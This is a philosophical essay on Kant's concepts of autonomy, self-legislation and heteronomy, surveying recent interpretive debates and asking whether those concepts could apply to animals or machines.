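# Kant's autonomy and self-legislation, and whether they extend to non-rational and synthetic systems

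## What Kant means by autonomy, and how to judge a claim to extend it

Autonomy, in the moral philosophy of Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), is a will's property of being a law to itself. The word joins the Greek for "self" and "law". In antiquity it meant a state's right to make its own laws, free of foreign rule and domestic tyranny. The philosopher Gransche, in *Normgiving Technology?*, credits Kant with the formative step of applying it to persons. Kant thought autonomy explains how anyone can have a moral duty at all, and he based a person's dignity on it. He grounded autonomy in rational nature, not in membership in the human species, so it is an open question whether another kind of being, such as an animal or a machine, could have it too.

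Philosophers disagree about whether Kant's concept of autonomy extends to non-rational and synthetic systems, partly because the word "autonomy" now has at least two other common uses. We therefore need to start with Kant's own concepts.

### Will, maxim and law

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant observes that everything in nature works according to laws, but that only a rational being can act according to its representation of laws (4:412 in the volume-and-page numbering Kant scholars use). A stone falls according to the law of gravity without having any idea of that law. A woman who returns a lost wallet because she thinks people should give back what is not theirs acts on a rule she has in mind. Kant calls the ability to act in this way the will. Because getting from a rule to an action takes reasoning, he identifies the will with practical reason, which is reason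 applied to deciding what to do.

A maxim is the principle on which someone actually acts. It reflects the agent's circumstances, often including ignorance and desires, and can be bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* gives its general form as "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E", where A is a kind of act, C a kind of circumstance and E an end. A law is a principle valid for every rational being, on which each ought to act.

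Kant calls a principle a hypothetical imperative if it holds only for people who have a certain aim. His examples are the instructions a physician needs to cure a patient and those a poisoner needs to kill one. The two sets are equally good as instructions, and each stops applying once its user gives up the aim. But nobody escapes a moral requirement, such as the duty not to lie, by ceasing to want something. Kant therefore looks for a categorical imperative, one that holds without any condition, and he thinks its content follows from the concept alone. If the imperative has no conditions, a maxim has nothing to conform to except lawfulness as such. This gives the imperative to act only on a maxim that one can, in the same act of willing, will as a universal law.

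This supreme principle is the Moral Law. For beings who can be tempted to break it, the principle takes the form of a command, which Kant calls the categorical imperative. Particular requirements, such as keeping promises or helping people in need, are moral laws that fall under the Moral Law.

### The false promise

Kant's best-known illustration is a man who needs money but knows that he cannot repay a loan and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, divides the test he should apply into four steps.

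The borrower first states his maxim honestly: when I am short of money, I will borrow and promise to pay it back, although I know that I never will. Next he recasts it as a law of nature, so that everyone in that position always makes such a promise. Then he tries to conceive of himself acting on his maxim in that world. Everybody there knows how people in need behave, so nobody believes a needy person's promise, and Kant remarks that people would laugh at it. But the plan works only if a lender does believe him. He cannot conceive of a world in which people both believe such promises and don't. Because the maxim fails at this third step, he has what Kant calls a perfect duty never to act on it, however convenient it would be.

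If it had passed, he would have gone on to a fourth step and asked whether he could will to live in such a world. A policy of never helping anyone fails this step. People could survive under it, but someone who adopts it will sometimes need help, and he would have willed that no one give it. The resulting duty to help is looser and leaves him some choice about whom to help and how much.

The test is for a contradiction in what a person wills, not for bad results. Kant grants that a lie may turn out badly for the liar, who loses other people's trust, and that a prudent man might keep his promises for that reason. But such a man is honest only as long as honesty benefits him. The liar's maxim doesn't contradict itself by itself, since people do get money by lying. The contradiction appears only when he tries to combine his plan with its universal version. Kant thinks that in practice a wrongdoer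 never wills the universal version. He wants the opposite rule to keep holding for everybody else, with an exception for himself, just this once.

The test may not follow from the bare idea of a universal law as tightly as Kant supposed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, commentators have long noticed that a rational will might conform to whatever laws are universally valid without being committed to checking its maxims in this way.

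### Autonomy and heteronomy

Kant reaches autonomy by asking why anyone would obey such a law. If the law came from outside the person, he would need a reason to obey it, either a reward he wants or a punishment he fears. The law would then hold for him only as long as he cared about the reward or punishment, which would make it hypothetical. Kant accuses every earlier moral philosopher of this mistake. They saw that duty binds people to laws, but it did not occur to them that the law might be a person's own and still be universal.

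Kant defines autonomy at 4:440 as "the characteristic of the will by which it is a law to itself", in the translation quoted in Schaab's *Kant on Autonomy of the Will*, and adds that this is so whatever the objects of willing are like. In the loan example, the object is money. If the man's principle rests on his wanting money, it depends on that object. But if he refuses to make the false promise because its maxim could not be a universal law, he has decided by the form of his own willing, and his reason would still hold if he wanted something else.

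Schaab distinguishes three aspects of Kant's autonomy. It is a metaphysical property of the will, which can act without being determined by outside causes. It is also a normative principle, the Moral Law, which Kant also calls the principle of autonomy. Finally, it implies a psychological capacity to recognize that principle and be moved by it. Showing that an animal or a machine can recognize a rule does not show that it has the other aspects of autonomy.

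Heteronomy is the opposite condition, in which the principle of a will comes from outside it. At 4:441 Kant says that heteronomy results whenever the will looks for its law anywhere except in the fitness of its own maxims to be universal laws. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) lists, among the theories Kant rejects on this ground, those that base duty on the will of God, on an order of values that exists independently of anyone's willing, or on human psychology. A person's own desires also count as outside the will, so a man who lies because he badly wants the money acts heteronomously, even though in the everyday sense he is following himself.

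Freedom from desire is not enough for autonomy either. Schaab discusses the twentieth-century philosopher W. D. Ross, who agreed with Kant that duties hold regardless of what people want. But Ross took duties to belong to the fundamental nature of the universe and denied that the will is a law to itself. For Kant, this is still heteronomy. A being that follows rules and wants nothing could therefore satisfy Ross's description of duty without meeting Kant's definition of autonomy.

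The lying borrower is still autonomous when he lies. If acting badly took away a person's autonomy, nobody could be responsible for acting badly. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant thought of autonomy primarily as a feature of persons, and only derivatively as a feature of single actions. The borrower keeps a will that can be a law to itself, and uses it to adopt a principle that serves his desire.

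### Rational beings, and a will without commands

Kant addresses his moral law to all rational beings. At 4:389 he writes that the command not to lie binds other rational beings as well as humans, because a moral law must hold necessarily. A principle that could be derived only from features particular to humans, such as their sympathies or fears, might have been different, and would give people at most a habit or a policy. Kant's argument therefore does not depend on membership of the human species, and a rational being with a different body and history would be under the same law. Kant excluded animals and automata because he thought they lacked reason.

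Kant considers one kind of non-human will at some length, the perfect or holy will, such as God's. A perfect will is under the Moral Law just as much as a human one, but it is not under a command, because commands are for those who may do otherwise. Kant says "ought" is out of place for a will that agrees with the law by its own nature, because the word expresses the relation between a law and a will that does not automatically follow it.

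A holy will conforms to the moral law because it represents something as good and has nothing in it that could draw it elsewhere. Unfailing regularity is not enough, since a planet never strays from its orbit but has no will. Training does not give a human being a holy will either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if someone trained her desires until they never pulled against her duty, each of them could have, and that possibility is enough to make morality a matter of duty for her.

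It also follows, as Schaab points out, that human beings need a feeling, respect for the law, to set against their inclinations, while a perfect will does not. The capacity to act from respect is therefore the form autonomy takes in creatures with inclinations. A candidate for autonomy cannot be ruled out merely because it lacks human moral feelings, though it would still need whatever those feelings serve in us.

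### Two other uses of the word

Much current writing on autonomy is about personal autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes this from the moral autonomy of Kant's tradition, describing it as a trait that people can show in any part of their lives, whether or not a moral obligation is at stake. Accounts of personal autonomy usually require some competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and some authenticity, meaning that the desires a person acts on are really her own. In Harry Frankfurt's influential version, she must want to be moved by the desires that move her.

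A swindler could have personal autonomy if he has thought hard about his way of life, found no manipulation behind it and endorsed it wholeheartedly, but he would still be acting on a maxim that he cannot will as a universal law. Endorsing a desire makes it more fully his own but does not make it a law. Personal autonomy also varies across areas of life, so a smoker who otherwise runs her affairs very well may be unable to resist cigarettes.

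Engineers use "autonomy" differently from Kant. Gransche reports that most people who speak of autonomous technology mean a system that works without a user monitoring or interrupting it. Such a system may carry its own energy supply, choose its means, adjust to its surroundings and learn from failed attempts. His example is a car that picks the route to Munich but does not question whether to go there. Gransche concludes that the two uses have only the word in common.

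Gransche is right that the car isn't fully autonomous, but his account of what it lacks needs correcting. He suggests that a fully autonomous car could announce that it would rather stay put and rev its engine because the vibration is pleasant. By Kant's standard, that car would be heteronomous, because its principle would come from something it enjoys. Gransche also proposes that an autonomous agent is one who decides on the exception, who can think a rule valid for all and suspend it for himself. Kant describes wrongdoers as doing exactly this at 4:424. Making an exception does show that the wrongdoer recognizes the law, which is some evidence of autonomy. But autonomy can't consist in making exceptions, because a perfect will is autonomous and never makes one. A machine's disobedience is therefore weaker evidence of autonomy than people tend to think.

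### The order of decisions

Whether some being is autonomous in Kant's sense depends on five decisions. Each relies on those before it.

1. Which law is self-given? It might be the Moral Law itself or the particular moral laws under it, and interpreters dispute this, as they dispute whether the giving is an act. If giving a law meant inventing its content, hardly any human being would qualify.

2. Why does it take reason? The wording at 4:440 mentions a will and a law and does not mention reason. If a will simply is practical reason, then autonomy without reason is a contradiction in terms. If reason comes in because of something it does, one can at least look for another way of doing it.

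3. Must the being grasp the Moral Law? Kant says that ordinary people do not think of the principle in its abstract form, yet always have it before their eyes when they judge. Some grasp short of being able to state the principle is therefore enough for humans, and the judge has to decide how far short it can fall.

4. Could something other than reason do the same work? Living things maintain themselves, and their parts can succeed or fail at what they are supposed to do, which looks to some philosophers like a standard with its source in the organism. Whether that is enough depends on what job the second decision gave to reason.

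5. Does this particular candidate have what the earlier answers require? Only at this point do observations of an animal or tests of a program become relevant.

The fifth decision is hard even after the other four are made. Kant held that people cannot fully uncover their own motives, because moral worth depends on inner principles that nobody sees. Judging other beings is harder still. His arguments mostly concern how each of us must regard herself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and they apply to other agents largely by analogy. The analogy is weak for a very different creature, which may only be imitating a moral person's conduct. People who start with the fifth decision, by looking at an impressive performance, usually end up answering the engineer's question.

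A new use of "autonomy" is not mistaken just because it is new. Gransche warns against using an older meaning to correct a newer one, since a still older meaning can usually be found, and Kant himself took the term from politics. Whether a new use is justified depends on how much of the original meaning it keeps. For example, speakers extended "flight" from birds to aeroplanes because aeroplanes also stay up in the air, whereas nothing is in the air when they say that time flies.

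An extension of Kant's concept of autonomy has to preserve two things. The first is a relation in which the being is subject to a standard that it can meet or fail, or at least could in principle violate if its will were imperfect, and in which the standard's authority comes from the being's own will or from whatever takes the will's place. The second is the concept's purpose, which Schaab identifies as explaining how moral obligation is possible. A philosopher who argues that something without reason can preserve both is proposing an extension, and may be wrong about it. One who preserves the relation but gives up unconditional obligation has a related concept, perhaps a useful one for biology, from which nothing yet follows about duty or dignity. One who keeps only the absence of supervision is no longer discussing Kant's concept, and would be using "autonomy" in two senses if they argued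 from that absence that a machine deserves respect or can be blamed for what it does.

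## Which law is self-legislated, and by whom

Gläser and Baiasu (2023) observe in *Aspects of Practical Bindingness in Kant* that Kant scholars agree on little about the Moral Law except that it binds everyone, whatever they happen to want. The usual explanation for why it binds people is that they give it to themselves. Kleingeld and Willaschek (2019) found in *Autonomy Without Paradox* that leading interpreters of Kant agreed he made this claim but disagreed about how to understand it. Whether these interpreters are right about Kant affects which other beings could be autonomous.

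### The paradox of self-legislation

Suppose a woman has no obligations until she gives herself a law, and she is considering a law against lying. If she has a reason to adopt it, that reason already has authority over her, so she has not imposed it on herself. If she has no reason, her choice is arbitrary, and she could just as well adopt a law in favour of lying. The philosopher Terry Pinkard, whom Kleingeld and Willaschek quote, derives the paradox from two demands he finds in Kant: we need a reason to impose a principle on ourselves, and nothing binds us unless we have imposed it.

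She could answer that she had legislated the reason as well. But O'Shea points out in *A Law of One's Own* that the same question then arises about that earlier law, and she could never begin if she had to work through an endless series of earlier laws. Eventually she has to rely on norms she did not make, both to justify legislating at all and to decide what to legislate.

Kleingeld and Willaschek describe two related problems with the idea that people enact the Moral Law themselves. First, Kant says the Moral Law holds unconditionally, but a law that depends on someone's having enacted it is conditional. Second, if one act of will could put a person under the law, another could release him from it, yet a man who borrows money on a false promise cannot escape his duty by revoking it. On this view, obligation would come from an act of will, which would make Kant a voluntarist, and he plainly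 wasn't one.

Bertea (2023), in *Is the Autonomy of the Will a Paradoxical Idea?*, argues that only a reductive understanding of autonomy leads to the paradox. Many of Kant's interpreters similarly keep the claim that the will gives itself the Moral Law, and look for a sense of "giving" that avoids the paradox.

### Two kinds of author

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797, 6:227), Kant distinguishes the author of a law from the author of the obligation to obey it. If a society of engineers writes a building code and a town council adopts it, the engineers are authors of the code, but the council is the author of the builders' obligation to follow it. Some commentators apply this distinction to the Moral Law. On this reading, nobody makes up the law's content, and the will is the author only of its binding force.

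This answers the worry that a self-legislating being would have to invent morality, but it doesn't resolve the paradox, which is about binding force. The council had reasons for adopting the code, such as preventing fires, that it did not create. It can also repeal the code. If the will relates to the Moral Law as the council relates to the code, we can still ask why the will adopted the law and why it cannot repeal it.

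The passage is also awkward to rely on. According to Kleingeld and Willaschek, the legislator in it is God, and Kant denies that God's legislation makes moral laws valid. In the *Religion* (1793), at 6:99, he says that we must think of God as commanding only genuine duties, which hold independently of the command. If God's legislation does not make a duty valid, human legislation can hardly do so.

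### Giving a law without enacting one

Karl Ameriks, Thomas Hill and Onora O'Neill take the legislator to be practical reason as such, not the individual. On this reading, an individual cannot repeal the law, just as she cannot repeal the rules of logic. The *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) offers some support for this view. Kant says there that pure reason gives a universal law "to the human being", and he calls reason "originally lawgiving" (5:31).

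Kleingeld and Willaschek reply that in this sentence reason gives the law and the human being receives it, so no single self is both legislator and subject. "Gives" may also mean only that reason presents the law to us, as Kant elsewhere says intuition gives us objects. The more impersonal and timeless the legislator becomes, the harder it is to understand legislation as something the will does.

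Andrews Reath accepts that consequence and gives up the idea of an enactment. On his view the nature of rational volition "supplies its own internal or formal principle", and this principle is the categorical imperative. It is roughly like adding up a restaurant bill. Nobody decrees that the total should be correct, but aiming at a correct total is part of what adding is, and someone who is adding knows she has that aim. For Reath, a person who wills rationally likewise understands herself to have certain formal aims, and she "gives law" in that this understanding guides her. *Self-Legislation and the Apriority of the Moral Law* (Kleingeld, 2023) reports Reath's further argument that if a subject complies with a law for the same reasons that would lead a legislator to enact it, she goes through the legislator's deliberation herself, and we may regard her as legislating.

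Reath's reading fits the definition at 4:440, where the will is "a law to itself", because that phrase doesn't mention enactment. But the phrase may not be about lawgiving at all. Kleingeld and Willaschek note that it echoes Paul's letter to the Romans. Paul calls certain heathens a law unto themselves because they find God's commandments in their own hearts, not because they had legislated them.

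Allen Wood takes self-legislation even less literally. He holds that the content and authority of the Moral Law do not depend on any act of will we could perform, and that Kant's talk of legislation is only a way of regarding the law. His textual evidence is that Kant repeatedly says we should "view" or "regard" ourselves as legislating. In a passage quoted in Bernstein's *Autonomy and Objective Moral Constructivism* (2023), Wood says the legislator we are to imagine is our will as it would be if it always followed the principles it recognizes as binding, rather than anyone's actual, corruptible will. The borrower who is tempted to lie can therefore think of the rule against lying as what he himself would will if he were fully reasonable. This thought has a real basis, because Wood takes practical reason to be a faculty with norms for its proper functioning, of which the Moral Law is the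 highest, and the faculty belongs to the borrower.

### Moral laws in the plural

Kleingeld and Willaschek reject the premise, shared by all these readings, that the will gives itself the Moral Law. They argue that Kant never clearly says this, even as a manner of speaking. On their reading, the laws Kant describes as self-legislated are particular moral laws, such as the law against lying or the law to promote other people's happiness, and he says only that we should act as if we were giving them.

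The rule against false promises counts as the borrower's own because he reaches it by his own reason when he tests his maxim. But he enacted nothing, since he legislated only in a thought experiment. He also did not enact the Moral Law, which required him to carry out the experiment.

This answers the paradox by conceding that the most basic principle is not self-imposed. Other interpreters resisted that conclusion because they assumed that a law the will does not legislate must come from outside the will, and would then be heteronomous. Kleingeld and Willaschek think there is a third possibility, that the Moral Law is a basic principle of practical reason which nobody legislated. They compare it to the principle of non-contradiction. Kant speaks of laws of logic, and nothing suggests that he thought they had a legislator.

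Kleingeld and Willaschek also find evidence in the passages where Kant asks directly about the law's authority. In the second *Critique* (5:46–47), he says that a justification of the Moral Law is neither possible nor needed, since we are conscious of the law a priori (independently of experience). In the third part of the *Groundwork*, he asks how a categorical imperative is possible, but he does not answer that we legislated it. They point out that this would have been the place to say so, and the omission is hard to explain on the standard view.

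The paradox may seem to return at the level of particular moral laws, because the law against lying is also supposed to hold unconditionally. They reply that this law's binding force comes from the Moral Law and not from the imagined legislation, so there is no act for anyone to take back. In the borrower's situation, obeying the Moral Law amounts to avoiding false promises, so he doesn't have two separate obligations.

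### Groundwork 4:431 and 4:438

At 4:431 Kant says that we must view the will as "self-legislating" as well as subject to the law, and as subject to the law precisely because it is self-legislating. The will can regard itself as the law's author.

If "the law" here is the Moral Law, this passage is the best evidence for the standard view, though Wood can still point to the word "view". But Kleingeld and Willaschek observe that Kant has not mentioned the principle of morality in the preceding passages, and that at 4:432 he restates the idea as that of a will "universally legislating through all its maxims". A person legislating through a maxim about loans would be legislating a law about loans. On this reading, "the law" would refer to moral laws in general. Kleingeld compares this to a police officer telling a driver who has just broken several traffic laws to obey the law. The German word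 for "self-legislating", *selbstgesetzgebend*, appears nowhere else in the *Groundwork*, whereas *Autonomie* appears 25 times.

The words "for that reason" are harder for them to explain. Kant seems to say that self-legislation helps explain why the law binds, while they trace its binding force to the Moral Law alone. They could answer that the rule against false promises binds the borrower because it follows from a principle of his own reason, and that "self-legislating" is Kant's term for this. That reading is possible, but it gives the words less meaning than they appear to have.

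At 4:438 Kant writes that every rational being must be able to regard itself as giving universal law with respect to "all laws he may ever possibly be subject to". Everyone is subject to the Moral Law, so "all laws" seems to include it. Kleingeld and Willaschek acknowledge this in a note, but reply that the passage is about legislating through maxims. A rational being must act "as if" its maxims made it a lawgiving member of the realm of ends, Kant's ideal community of rational beings under common laws. Kant then mentions the Moral Law separately, as the "formal principle of these maxims". *Kant's Formula of Autonomy* (Kleingeld 2023) likens the categorical imperative to a constitution and particular moral laws to the statutes passed under it, since a constitutional rule about which statutes are valid is not itself one of the statutes.

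The "as if" at 4:438 counts against reading Kant as describing a real act of legislation, and the emphasis on maxims favours moral laws in the plural over Wood's reading. The word "all" remains the best evidence on the other side. Kleingeld and Willaschek claim only that nothing in Kant's text requires a non-literal reading such as Reath's, which seems right. They do not claim to have ruled such a reading out.

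### Replies from other Kant scholars

In 2023 the journal *Philosophia* published an exchange on these proposals. Bernstein finds the alternative readings of Kant's passages plausible but objects that John Rawls had already offered such a reading. Rawls taught that the Moral Law is a priori and that we regard ourselves as legislating the particular duties under it. Kleingeld welcomes him as an ally. She says that a reading is standard if authors assert it without arguing for it, and that one exception in lectures to students does not make it any less standard. She adds that Rawls thought the law's a priori status was not central to Kant's doctrine, whereas she considers it crucial. This part of the dispute is mostly about credit. If anything, Kleingeld's case is stronger because Rawls reached a similar reading independently.

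A more serious criticism is that Kleingeld and Willaschek conflate what makes the Moral Law valid with what moral obligation is. At 4:439 Kant defines obligation as the dependence of a will that is not absolutely good on the principle of autonomy, so a holy will has no obligations. Bernstein concludes that an account of obligation must discuss imperfect wills, their motives and their freedom. Kleingeld answers that the article was only about whether Kant derives the law's force from an act of self-legislation, and that this question doesn't require a full theory of obligation. The answer is fair, but it limits what the reading achieves. If Schaab is right that the concept of autonomy is meant to explain how moral obligation is possible, then calling the Moral Law a basic principle of reason is only part of the explanation.

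Bernstein also doubts that there is anything between autonomy and heteronomy. On Rawls's interpretation, Kant recognized only two possibilities. Either the law depends on some object we want, or pure practical reason determines its own object. Much of this disagreement looks verbal. The supposed third possibility is a form of autonomy if "autonomy" covers any law whose source is one's own reason, but not if the word requires legislating. Kleingeld stresses that she, Willaschek, Rawls, Wood and Reath all take the Moral Law to be an a priori principle that arises from the nature of practical reason. Another contributor, Christoph Hanisch, would still call acknowledging its authority a way of legislating it.

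Sorin Baiasu's objection concerns the political side of Kant's language. One version of the categorical imperative in the *Groundwork*, which interpreters call the Formula of Autonomy, requires us to act so that the will can regard itself as legislating universally through its maxim. This formula is missing from the *Metaphysics of Morals*, which Kleingeld attributes to a change in Kant's politics. In 1784, while writing the *Groundwork*, Kant taught his students that a law is just if the whole people could agree to it, whether or not anyone asks them. An unelected ruler could therefore legislate justly, provided that he did not, for example, write in exceptions for his favourites. Under the formula, someone testing a maxim imagines herself in that ruler's position. By 1797 Kant held that citizens must actually consent, through elected delegates, so the comparison no longer fitted.

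Baiasu (2023), in *How Far Do We Self-legislate?*, replies that even if Kant did abandon the principle, he had no need to. He and Marie Newhouse argue that representatives of the people make the laws in both of Kant's theories. Kleingeld answers that these representatives have different roles. In the earlier theory the enlightened ruler decides for the people, while in the later one delegates carry out what the citizens have decided, much like the delegates of the old Dutch Republic, who had to return to their provinces for new instructions if the terms of an agreement changed.

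Baiasu seems to have the stronger case, partly because of evidence that Kleingeld supplies. Kleingeld notes that in 1797 Kant denied the vote to most of the population, including all women, and that voters stood to everyone else as the earlier ruler had stood to his subjects. The old model was therefore still available to him. She also mentions Kant's remark at 6:225 that you find out whether a maxim qualifies as a universal law by thinking of yourself as giving universal law through it. Kleingeld could still be right about why Kant dropped the formula, even if he didn't have to. She also agrees that the moral test itself stayed the same.

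Her other explanation is more informative about who the legislator is. In the *Groundwork*, Kant uses one word, *Wille*, both for the will that gives laws and for the will subject to them. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he distinguishes *Wille*, now practical reason as the source of laws, from *Willkür*, the power of choice that adopts maxims. *Wille* then gives laws to *Willkür*, so the will is no longer a law to itself. Kleingeld suggests that the autonomous self in the later work is the whole human being, who has both capacities. Bernstein thinks that Kant already relies on the distinction in the *Groundwork* and that we cannot make sense of 4:440 without it. If she is right, then even on Kant's original definition we should look for two capacities in any other candidate for autonomy, one that sets the standard and one that makes the choices.

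### Self-legislation all the way down

Some contemporary philosophers, whom O'Shea calls radical constructivists, want all authority over our choices to come from self-legislation. Constructivists hold that norms result from a procedure of practical reasoning. Rawls was a moderate constructivist. He constructed principles of political justice from materials he did not claim to have constructed, such as a conception of persons as free and equal. Radical constructivists allow themselves no such materials. O'Shea argues that self-legislation is then "either redundant or arbitrary". It is redundant if prior reasons settle what to legislate, and arbitrary if nothing does.

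Sharon Street accepts the second result. In her view, a person's reasons depend on her own judgments, which must be consistent with one another but need not agree with anyone else's. Christine Korsgaard wants to avoid this, and argues that anyone who acts at all must value her own rational agency. O'Shea replies that her argument shows only that a person needs some identity to act from, such as brother, vegetarian or philosopher, and not which one to choose. Morality forbids some identities and requires others, but he thinks Korsgaard leaves us with little more than consistency and preference for choosing among the many in between. He grants that preference is enough to decide whether to read W. G. Sebald or Iris Murdoch on a train, but not what sort of person to be. He thinks O'Neill's version, which relies on reason's discipline of itself, also fails to provide norms unconditional enough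 to guide legislation.

The charge is weaker against Kant than against Korsgaard. Kant never says that all reasons for action come from self-legislation. The reasons behind hypothetical imperatives don't, and a maxim that passes his test may be merely permissible. If Kleingeld and Willaschek are right, he doesn't put self-legislation at the foundation of morality either. O'Shea's own proposal, which he takes from the rationalist philosopher Christian Wolff (1679–1754), is that the law already has authority and we make it our own through reason, rather than creating it. A Kantian can accept this only if the authority lies in the person's own reason, because following a law whose authority lies in the nature of the universe, as it did for Ross, is heteronomy.

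### What each reading asks of a candidate

Taken literally, self-legislation requires an act by which a being puts itself under the Moral Law. No human can point to such an act, and even if one existed, it could not produce an unconditional law. It would be unfair to demand this act of anything else, so the objection that a machine's makers installed its law needs a better basis than the claim that humans enacted theirs.

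Reath's reading requires a constitutive principle, one the candidate must follow to count as willing rationally at all. The candidate must also be conscious of the aims this involves. A clock has to keep time to work as a clock, but it doesn't understand that this is its purpose.

On Wood's view, a candidate for autonomy needs a conception of itself that lets it think of the law as its own. This means distinguishing what it actually wills from what it would will if it were fully reasonable. A being with no idea of its own failings could not do this, unless its will was perfect and it had no failings.

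Kleingeld and Willaschek's reading requires a procedure for testing maxims. The candidate must have maxims, imagine them as laws for everyone including itself, and recognize when it cannot will both a maxim and the corresponding law. Carrying out these steps is not enough for autonomy, even though they can be written down and so seem the easiest requirement to meet. A student can test the borrower's maxim as an exercise when she has no loan to decide about. The result has authority over her own choices only because the Moral Law is a principle of her own practical reason. Reath and Wood also locate the law in practical reason, so whether a being without reason could be autonomous depends on what reason contributes.

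## Why Kant ties self-legislation to reason

Kant first links will to reason at 4:412, where he identifies the will with practical reason because deriving an action from a law requires reason. For example, a doctor who knows that a drug lowers fevers still has to see that her patient has a fever, that the drug would help, and that she should therefore give it now.

This shows at most that having a will requires reason. A poisoner reasons from rules to actions just as the doctor does, and every rule he follows may serve something he wants. Kant still has to show that a rational will can be a law to itself, which he tries to do in the third part of the *Groundwork* by appealing to freedom.

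### From freedom to a law

At 4:446 Kant describes the will as a kind of causality that living beings have insofar as they are rational. A free will can produce effects without alien causes determining it. Everything that lacks reason works by natural necessity, which means alien causes set it going, as one billiard ball sets another rolling.

Independence from alien causes is only a negative description of a free will. To give a positive one, Kant adds the premise that every cause produces its effect according to a law. A free will is a cause, so it must also work according to some law. Otherwise its effects would be random, and Kant thinks a lawless free will is an absurdity. If a woman's arm jerked for no reason at all, she would be independent of alien causes, but she would not have done anything.

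The law of a free will cannot be a law of nature, because under those laws something else always determines the cause to act. Kant concludes that a free will must be its own law, and so freedom is autonomy (4:447). Such a will cannot take its principle from an object it wants, so its only principle is that its maxims be fit to serve as universal laws, which is the moral law. Kant says that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same. A will can be under a law and still break it, so this doesn't mean that free people always act well.

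The weakest step is the one from a law of one's own to a law for everyone. A man who resolves always to be the last to leave a party has given himself a rule, but it binds nobody else. Thorpe and Demirli (2024), in *Three aspects of Kantian Autonomy*, respond by distinguishing the capacity to govern oneself from the capacity to give laws that also bind others. Most recent commentators treat self-government as Kant's basic idea, and it seems that a being could have that capacity even if it were alone in the universe. Thorpe and Demirli think the capacity to give common laws is more basic, and that it requires other agents. They compare it to making a contract. An offer becomes binding only when the other party accepts it, although its content stays the same, and a maxim likewise becomes a law when everyone else takes it up. On this view, a lawgiver needs reason partly because she must be able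 to propose principles that other rational beings could accept.

### Acting under the idea of freedom

Kant has not yet shown that any rational being is free. He says that experience of human nature cannot show this, because his conclusion has to cover all rational beings, and he doesn't think theoretical philosophy can prove it either. Instead, at 4:448, he asserts that a being that cannot act except under the idea of freedom is really free for practical purposes. He says in a note that the laws that would bind a free being also bind a being that can act only under the idea of freedom, so he can leave the theoretical question open.

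Kant's argument starts from judgment. He says that reason cannot knowingly take direction from elsewhere in its judgments, because the person would then attribute the judgment to an impulse and not to her reason. For example, a juror who becomes convinced that a hypnotist has fixed her verdict can still predict that she will vote to convict, but she can no longer regard the vote as her assessment of the evidence. Reason must therefore regard itself as the author of its principles. Since the will is reason applied to action, the same holds when a person decides what to do.

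Autonomy requires reason, although this isn't explicit in its definition, because only a being that can ask whether its grounds are good can treat some influences as alien and others as its own.

But the argument shows only how the juror must regard herself while she deliberates. An observer can extend it to another being only after establishing that the being judges and acts on grounds, and correct verdicts alone would not establish that. The juror could also be wrong about herself. Kant concedes that he has not proved freedom to be actual, even in human beings, and the freedom we can't help attributing to ourselves might be an illusion.

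### The reciprocity thesis

The Kant scholar Henry Allison gave the name "reciprocity thesis" to the claim that freedom and the Moral Law imply each other. According to Tenenbaum, in *The Idea of Freedom and Moral Cognition in Groundwork III*, all commentators agree that Kant held some version of it in his mature works, but they disagree about how he argues from one to the other.

Reath (1993), in *Intelligible character and the reciprocity thesis*, summarizes Allison's own argument. Rational agents must be able to justify what they do. If an agent is free in the strong sense that prior causes do not settle her choices, she must also be able to justify her most fundamental maxims. She can't do this by citing facts about her nature, such as her ambition, because we can still ask why she lets ambition guide her. Her justification has to rest on considerations that do not depend on who she happens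 to be.

This explains why a free agent needs a principle she can defend to others, but it may not establish the Moral Law. An egoist could defend the principle that everyone should pursue their own advantage, since it doesn't refer to anything peculiar to him. To rule out that principle, Allison has to show that impersonal justification requires the universal-law test, and not just a principle that anyone could adopt.

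Kant also worries, at 4:450, that we assume we are free in order to regard ourselves as under moral laws, and then say that we are under those laws because we are free. He compares the two concepts to different fractions with the same value. Reducing 2/4 and 3/6 to 1/2 shows that they are equal, but not whether there is half of anything. He answers that we regard ourselves from two standpoints. Our senses, including our inner sense of our own feelings, show us only how things affect us. But reason produces ideas that go beyond anything the senses supply, so a rational being must also count itself as a member of an intelligible world, whose laws are grounded in reason alone.

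Three years later, Kant put the relation differently. In the preface to the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he calls freedom the *ratio essendi* of the moral law, the condition of there being such a law, and the law the *ratio cognoscendi* of freedom, the means by which we know we are free. Our consciousness of the law, which he calls a fact of reason, now comes before our knowledge of freedom.

Whether the moral law follows from freedom by definition matters for other candidates for autonomy. Kant says at 4:447 that morality follows from freedom by mere analysis of the concept, yet in the next sentence he calls its principle synthetic, meaning that analysis of concepts cannot establish it. Thorpe and Demirli think he should have said that the step *would* be analytic if freedom were given to us, as he does at 5:31. On their reading, independence from alien causes and self-legislation are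 different concepts that apply to the same beings. If so, showing that a being is independent of outside control would still leave the need for an argument that it gives itself a law.

### O'Neill's gap between rationality and freedom

O'Neill (1989) points out in *Reason and autonomy in Grundlegung III* that, up to 4:450, Kant has shown only that rational beings are capable of autonomy if they are free, and are under the Moral Law if they are capable of autonomy. Human beings may be rational only in the sense that they are good at finding means to whatever they desire, in which case there would be a gap between their rationality and their freedom, and Kant's conception of autonomy would be irrelevant to them.

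She also asks why obeying reason isn't another kind of heteronomy. A person's desires are at least as much a part of her as the principles of logic are, so why should only the desires count as alien? O'Neill answers that independence from alien causes strictly means independence from everything contingent, including contingent facts about the agent. A woman's craving for sugar is her own, but it depends on her metabolism, her upbringing and what she had for lunch. A principle that holds for every rational agent doesn't depend on any such facts. Still, this argument shows only that if reason has authority, it has the same authority for everyone.

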